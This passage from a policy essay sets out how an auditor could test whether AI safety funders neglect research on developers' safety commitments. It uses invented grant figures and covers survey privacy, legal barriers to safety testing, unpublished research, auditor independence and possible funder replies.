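
**Missed grants.** If a check shows that the readers recognise only 80% of relevant grants, the estimated number of relevant grants rises from 4 to 5 and the ratio from 0.125 to 0.16. If they miss the same share of relevant applications, the estimated number of those rises from 30 to 37.5, the supply factor rises from 0.375 to 0.47, and the selection factor stays the same. If they miss grants but not applications, because the funder's grant descriptions are vague, the supply factor stays at 0.375 and the selection factor rises to 0.42. Missed grants would explain the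 whole gap only if the readers had recognised just one relevant grant in eight.

**Other funders.** Suppose the other funders in the field have made 600 grants, 46 of them on the question. Adding the first funder's grants brings the total to 1,000, of which 80 would be expected to address the question and 50 do. The ratio for the whole field is 0.63, or 0.78 if readers recognise 80% of relevant grants across all funders. If the benchmark is the experts' 3% instead, the expected number falls to 30, and the field has two-thirds more grants than that. The auditor has good evidence that this funder is unusually unlikely to support work on the question, but whether the field neglects it depends on the benchmark.

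### Projects that researchers can't start or publish

An auditor can't tell from applications why so few researchers applied. Suppose the auditor in the example lists the 40 people who could plausibly have done this research and asks whether they dropped a project on it. Thirty-two reply, and ten of them report one dropped project each. Even if all eight people who didn't reply had also dropped one, that would account for only 18 of the 50 missing applications. The field probably has too few people who can do this work, or too few who have thought of it.

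An auditor can easily reach nearly everyone in a small field, but protecting them is hard. A description such as "a former employee of a developer who wanted to study its testing" may identify one person, and the funder may be the main source of money for everyone on the list. Having respondents roll a die before answering would protect them, but with ten true cases among 32 replies, the rolls alone would leave the estimate uncertain by about four people in either direction. An outside organisation could instead collect the answers and give the auditor only totals for broad groups of reasons.

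Legal risk is one reason to drop such a project. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that the rules AI companies use to prevent misuse also discourage good-faith safety testing. A researcher who tries to make a model produce dangerous instructions can look like a criminal doing the same thing, and may lose their account or face legal action. The paper proposes a "safe harbour", in which companies promise not to suspend or sue people for safety research in the public interest.

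This means that the companies under study can cause a low supply factor. More grant money won't help a researcher whose account has been suspended, though a funder could pay for legal advice or negotiate access. O'Brien and colleagues also mention the cost of using advanced models and suggest that companies waive it for organisations with little money. To tell whether access is the problem, an auditor can compare questions that require special access to a model with similar questions that require only public documents. If only the first kind has few applications, access is a likely cause.

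Relying on public documents can also skew an audit. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It leaves out OpenAI, which doesn't file with the commission but is linked to more incidents than any included company except Alphabet. An audit of research on safety commitments might find several studies of Alphabet and none of OpenAI only because Alphabet has to publish more.

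Researchers also withhold some work because it's dangerous. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on a defence against misuse could show attackers how to get around it, whereas research on how models work internally is relatively safe to publish. Some of the work that seems to be missing on defences may therefore exist but be unpublished. If an auditor expects 40 projects and finds 10, secrecy explains the whole gap only if the other 30, or 75% of the total, are secret. Companies and government institutes could help by telling a trusted outsider how many secret projects they have on each subject, without revealing titles or results. Danger is a poor explanation for a lack of research on safety commitments, because a study of whether a company did its promised tests needn't reveal how to build a weapon. A company may still want to keep its testing records confidential.

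Researchers can also make a project hard to find by changing its name. The title of O'Brien and colleagues' report on their *Expert Survey* uses the phrase "AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities", but the survey's listing for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, uses "AI Safety & Security Research Priorities". A search for "AI safety" in titles would find only the second. Neither version explains the difference. Grantees have an incentive to use whichever word a funder prefers, so they might call a study of broken commitments a project on "transparency" or "model evaluation". When a topic has plentiful funding, researchers can also mention it in projects that have little to do with it, as with the NIH grants that mentioned Alzheimer's. The best protection against both errors is to read what a project proposed to do and, later, what it did.

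### Who could do the audit

An auditor needs enough technical knowledge to classify the grants and enough independence to criticise the funders. Few people in AI safety have both. METR's work on the Hugging Face incident is a useful precedent for access. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed no information important to their conclusions.

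The same team would be less suited to auditing philanthropic funders, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund has backed METR and Coefficient Giving backs Redwood. A government institute may have a similar conflict of interest if it runs joint programmes with the funders. Academics who study science policy are more independent, but they would need help from safety researchers to recognise relevant grants.

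Several funders could pay a university team a fixed fee in advance. Safety researchers would advise the team on what each grant is about, but would not choose the benchmark or write the conclusions. The agreement should guarantee the team access to rejected applications and the right to publish without the funders' approval. The team should register its questions and benchmarks before seeing the data, and list any money its members have received from the funders. If a funder removes confidential details, the team should report whether those details affected the results. Two teams with different sources of income could classify the same sample of grants to test whether the source of income affects the classifications.

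Without the funders' cooperation, an auditor could still use public records to estimate the ratio for each question, but not the supply and selection factors. For a funder like Coefficient Giving, which mostly approaches grantees itself, an auditor with full access could use the funder's internal list of ideas in place of applications and see which ones it pursued.

### How funders might reply

A funder might justify a low ratio by saying that it specialises deliberately, which can be a good reason. Delaney and colleagues point out that institutions have different strengths. Universities, for example, are well placed to study how models work internally, because the research doesn't always need the largest models and produces publishable papers. Specialisation can also fill gaps that companies leave. Only two of the 80 company papers were about safety by design, but ARIA, a British government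 agency, had committed £59 million to one branch of it. A philanthropist who looked only at company papers might have paid for work that was already generously funded.

Specialisation is a complete answer only if somebody else does the neglected work. In the invented example, the other funders would need 48 grants on safety commitments to meet the 8% benchmark, and they have 46. They fund roughly their own share, so they don't make up for any of the first funder's missing 28. If the first funder had announced its specialisation and directed applicants elsewhere, its low ratio would be easier to defend, but the shortfall across the field would be the same.

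The funder might also say that the rejected applications were weak. To test this, the auditor can hide the applicants' names and the funder's decisions and ask outside reviewers to judge the 30 applications together with a random sample of others. Suppose the reviewers would fund 40% of the sample but only 20% of the applications on safety commitments. The selection factor then splits into two parts:

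0.333 = (20% / 40%) × (13.3% / 20%) = 0.5 × 0.67

The 0.5 is due to weaker applications, and the 0.67 is due to the funder being harsher than the reviewers. The funder would be right about most of the difference. It could help applicants with their methods, which would do more good than lowering its standards. But reviewers from the same small field might share the funder's preferences, so some should come from subjects such as accounting or environmental regulation, where researchers already study whether companies keep their promises.

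A third possible reply is that the research wouldn't change anything, perhaps because developers would ignore a finding that they had broken a commitment. The funder should be able to say what evidence would change its mind, and whether it applies the same standard to the research it supports. The auditor can then ask regulators and the developers' customers what they would do differently if they had the answer. If the funder's donors own shares in an AI developer, the auditor should report that interest and check whether funders without that interest fund research on the question more often.

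A funder may need confidential evidence to support its reply, such as private grants on the question or a large grant under negotiation. It can show this evidence to the auditor, who adds the grants to the count without naming the recipients. In the example, two private grants would raise the count from 4 to 6 and the ratio from 0.125 to 0.19. The auditor should also compare the amounts of money, in case one grant is very large.
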